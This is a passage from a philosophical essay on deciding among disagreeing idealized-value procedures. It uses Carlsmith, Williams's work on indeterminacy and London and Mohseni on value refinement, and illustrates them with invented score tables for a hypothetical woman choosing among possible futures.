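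But adding scores makes sense only if the columns share a scale, and these don't. Multiplying the P1 column by 7 would change none of her preferences, but it would give the incomprehensible pursuits the highest total.

One repair is to rescale each column so that the worst of the five futures gets 0 and the best gets 1. The plural civilization then averages about 0.92, the happy descendants 0.68 and the incomprehensible pursuits 0.58. But the scale now depends on which futures are on the list. If the list gained a sixth future that she would value enormously after P3, P4 and P5 but find middling after P1 and P2, the differences between the original futures would shrink to almost nothing in the P3, P4 and P5 columns. P1 and P2 would then determine the ranking of the original five, and the happy descendants would overtake the plural civilization.

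Even someone with a common scale has to say what the probabilities are about. An epistemicist can say they are about which procedure is correct. Williams thinks it matters whether this uncertainty is about facts or values. Suppose one option is worth 1 if some vague condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, the case is borderline, and another option is certainly worth 0.8. If your uncertainty is factual, the first option has an expected value of 0.5, so you should take the second. If it is about value, Williams thinks you should not average over it. The first option is then worth either 1 or 0, and you can't tell which option you ought to take. He is inclined to treat uncertainty about vague moral rules as factual, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

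Both kinds occur in the woman's situation. If she hasn't gone through P4, she is unsure what her copies would conclude after centuries of debate. That is a factual question, and averaging over the possible answers seems fine. Which procedure deserves authority over her looks much more like a question about value. If nothing makes any procedure correct, there is no fact to assign probabilities to.

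### Choosing what to value

Carlsmith draws a more radical lesson at the end of *On the limits of idealized values*, using Ruth Chang's contrast between passive and active ethics. A passive idealizer treats her idealized values as a realist treats the true values, as an existing standard that she should try to match.

Carlsmith argues that this can be circular. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and one day you have full information. If you ask what you should do, the answer is whatever you would do in your current position. But what you would do is try to do what you should. You have nothing left to learn, so you have to choose. He grants that some versions of the theory avoid the circle, such as those that rely on desires, which can arise without a decision.

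He still thinks idealized selves can be useful, and he treats them all as possible advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, with endless patience, and he trusts its judgement a good deal. The ghost could copy itself, build a civilization of ghosts and experiment with new kinds of mind. He would trust the ghosts less as they became stranger, and eventually whether they had gone wrong would be more for him to decide than to discover.

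On this view, the woman's five procedures give her five advisers, and she has to decide which one to listen to. She will regard the happy descendants as a loss if she sides with the self who guarded her friendships, and welcome them if she sides with any of the others. This view explains better than the other approaches why she could know all five results and still have a decision to make.

Critics will ask how such a choice differs from tossing a coin. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer, though he points out that someone choosing what to value cares a great deal about the result, unlike someone tossing a coin between identical options. A second problem is that Carlsmith lets a person reject her idealized self even when every procedure leads to it, so the woman could refuse to condemn the miserable workers' future even though all five procedures condemn it. She can keep the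 agreement rule's firm verdicts only if she limits her choosing to cases where the procedures disagree.

### Making up your mind

Williams (2011) has a theory of what to do in those cases. He argues in *Classicism and Indeterminacy* that acting under indeterminacy differs from acting under uncertainty, and he uses a well-known example to show how. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a flood is coming. Blocking A saves everyone if they are in A and kills everyone if they are in B, and blocking B does the reverse. If you do nothing, one miner will drown. When you think the shafts equally likely, doing nothing is clearly right, although you know that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten.

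On Williams's account, indeterminacy removes the case for hedging. An accident might leave a patient in a state where nothing settles whether he is still alive. If he is alive, the doctors should give him the best life support, which is extremely expensive. If he is dead, they should give him none. They also have a cheap, less effective treatment. If the doctors were merely unsure whether he was alive, the cheap treatment could be a sensible hedge. But if the matter is indeterminate, the cheap treatment is wrong whether he is alive or dead, so it is determinately wrong. Either of the other options is permitted in a weak sense, because an observer who takes no side on whether he is alive can't say which was wrong. Williams compares this weak permission to decriminalizing something without fully legalizing it.

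This has an unwelcome result for compromises between futures. Carlsmith's two galaxy-sized selves each gave 1,000 units of value to a favourite world and nothing to the other's. If each would value a shared universe at 900, because the first half of the resources does most of the good, sharing is still worse by each self's standard than giving that self everything. Williams's reasoning therefore makes sharing determinately wrong but permits giving the whole universe to one of them. Someone who averaged the two standards with equal weights would score the shared universe at 900 and either of the others at 500.

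A supporter of the agreement rule doesn't have to follow Williams here, because her view also fits the maximality rule, which forbids an option only if some single alternative is determinately better. Neither favourite world is determinately better than sharing, since each is worthless to one of the selves, so sharing is allowed. The agreement rule compares futures, but she needs another principle for choosing among those it doesn't rank.

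In the miners' case and the patient's case, the agent faces a single choice. On Williams's later account, which he calls "mind-making", when it is indeterminate what you ought to do, you may do anything that is not determinately wrong, but you have to make up your mind in a way that goes beyond the present choice. Someone who decides that her drunken words to Mary were a promise, and votes accordingly, also judges that words like those are promises and resolves to act on that judgement on later occasions. She does so knowing that the judgement has no further ground.

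Williams thinks this explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable. Having judged that she promised, the voter thinks that voting for Fred would have been wrong, but she could easily have judged the other way and voted for him. Her choice may be right, but she reached it in an unreliable way. Williams concludes that a moral agent will avoid these judgement calls where she can and take an option that is determinately right if there is one.

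If the woman is choosing among all five futures and wants the best, she may choose only the plural civilization, the happy descendants or the incomprehensible pursuits, since only these three are best after at least one procedure.

### Two decisions about one future

The demand to stick with a judgement matters most when choices come in sequence. Suppose the plural civilization is on course. The woman can first decide whether to let art and friendship die out, which would turn it into the happy descendants. Later she can decide whether to restore them, and restoring them would do enough damage to cost a point after every procedure. These are the possible outcomes, using the invented scores from before:

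| Outcome | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep art and friendship | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Let them go | 6 | 7 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Let them go, then restore them | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

At the first decision, it is indeterminate whether letting them go is better, because P1 and P2 lead her to think so and the others don't. At the second, it is indeterminate whether restoring them is better, because P3, P4 and P5 lead her to think so and the others don't. If she follows P2 the first time and P3 the second, she ends up in the last row. That row is worse than the first row in every column, so two choices that each looked permissible have left the future determinately worse than it needed to be.

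Williams gives this as the reason for making the commitment open-ended. The agent relied on P1 and P2 when she gave up art and friendship, so she should keep to those procedures, and under both she would leave things as they are. She doesn't have to settle on a single procedure, only to set aside the ones that counted against her first choice. Williams adds that standard decision theory gives the same result when applied to whole plans. If the agent compares the three rows at the start, it is determinate that she should not choose the last.

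The argument seems to prove less than he asks for, though. If art and friendship could be restored without loss, so that the last row matched the first, she could change her mind and be no worse off. The threat of ending up worse off gives her a reason not to complete a losing sequence, but no reason to keep a judgement she could reverse without loss. Williams can still say that the commitment comes from the judgement itself, since someone who has concluded that one reading is right needs a reason to drop it.

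Drift also raises a problem that a single agent doesn't face, because different people may make the two decisions. Suppose one generation lets art and friendship go, and its grandchildren restore them. Each makes a judgement call that no neutral observer could criticize, and nobody changes her mind, but the future still ends up in the last row. A resolution binds only the person who made it, and the grandchildren can no longer reach the first row, so it is indeterminate whether they should stop at the second. The best chance to prevent this comes at the first decision, when the woman can ask whether her successors are likely to continue what she begins.

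### Refining values before choosing

She may also be able to avoid the judgement call by thinking harder about her options first. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a result about when this is worthwhile. They start from the fact that people choose between broadly described options. Someone who picks "loosen the old customs" accepts a range of ways of doing it, without having thought about which of them she would like.

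Suppose the woman values the bundle at 3 on a single scale. She expects that if she distinguished two equally likely ways of loosening the customs, one would be worth 5 and the other 1, though she can't yet say which. The average is still 3, but once she has drawn the distinction she can choose the option worth 5, so refining gains her 2 points.

The general theorem mainly assumes that she doesn't expect refinement to raise or lower her valuation of the bundle on average, and that she thinks its parts might differ in value. If refining loses no value, it then has a positive expected gain. If each round loses a fixed amount of value and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With expected gains of 2, 1 and 0.3 points and a loss of 0.5 points per round, she should refine twice and then act, for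 an expected net gain of 2 points.

London and Mohseni also apply the idea to dilemmas, where it bears most directly on disagreement among procedures. In a dilemma, two values conflict, and the agent may have no acceptable way to weigh them. Describing one of the options in more detail can reveal a version that does better on both values, which she can choose without weighing them. In a parallel case between two people, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. They think that any gain for one is a loss for the other until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

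The woman could look for something similar. Perhaps the happy descendants could lose most of our customs but keep friendship, and perhaps she would score that future 7, 8, 9, 7 and 8 after the five procedures. It would then score higher than the plural civilization under every procedure, so it would be determinately better, and she would not have to choose among them. Describing the futures in more detail can turn up an option that all the procedures favour, even though learning more about the procedures can't settle a question on which they really disagree.

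How often this happens is unclear. London and Mohseni prove only that, with two values, the chance is greater than zero if the agent hasn't ruled such an option out. An option that has to win after each of five procedures will presumably be rarer, and with hundreds of procedures it could be very rare.

Their results also apply to people spelling out commitments they already have, and exclude experiences that change what a person prefers. The results therefore cover her spelling out what she means by "friendship". They probably don't cover P1, in which she tries every way of life she can, so the theorem gives her no reason to go through it. Delay matters too. If values keep drifting while she thinks, some of the futures she is distinguishing may become unreachable, and she should stop refining sooner than she would if they stayed available.
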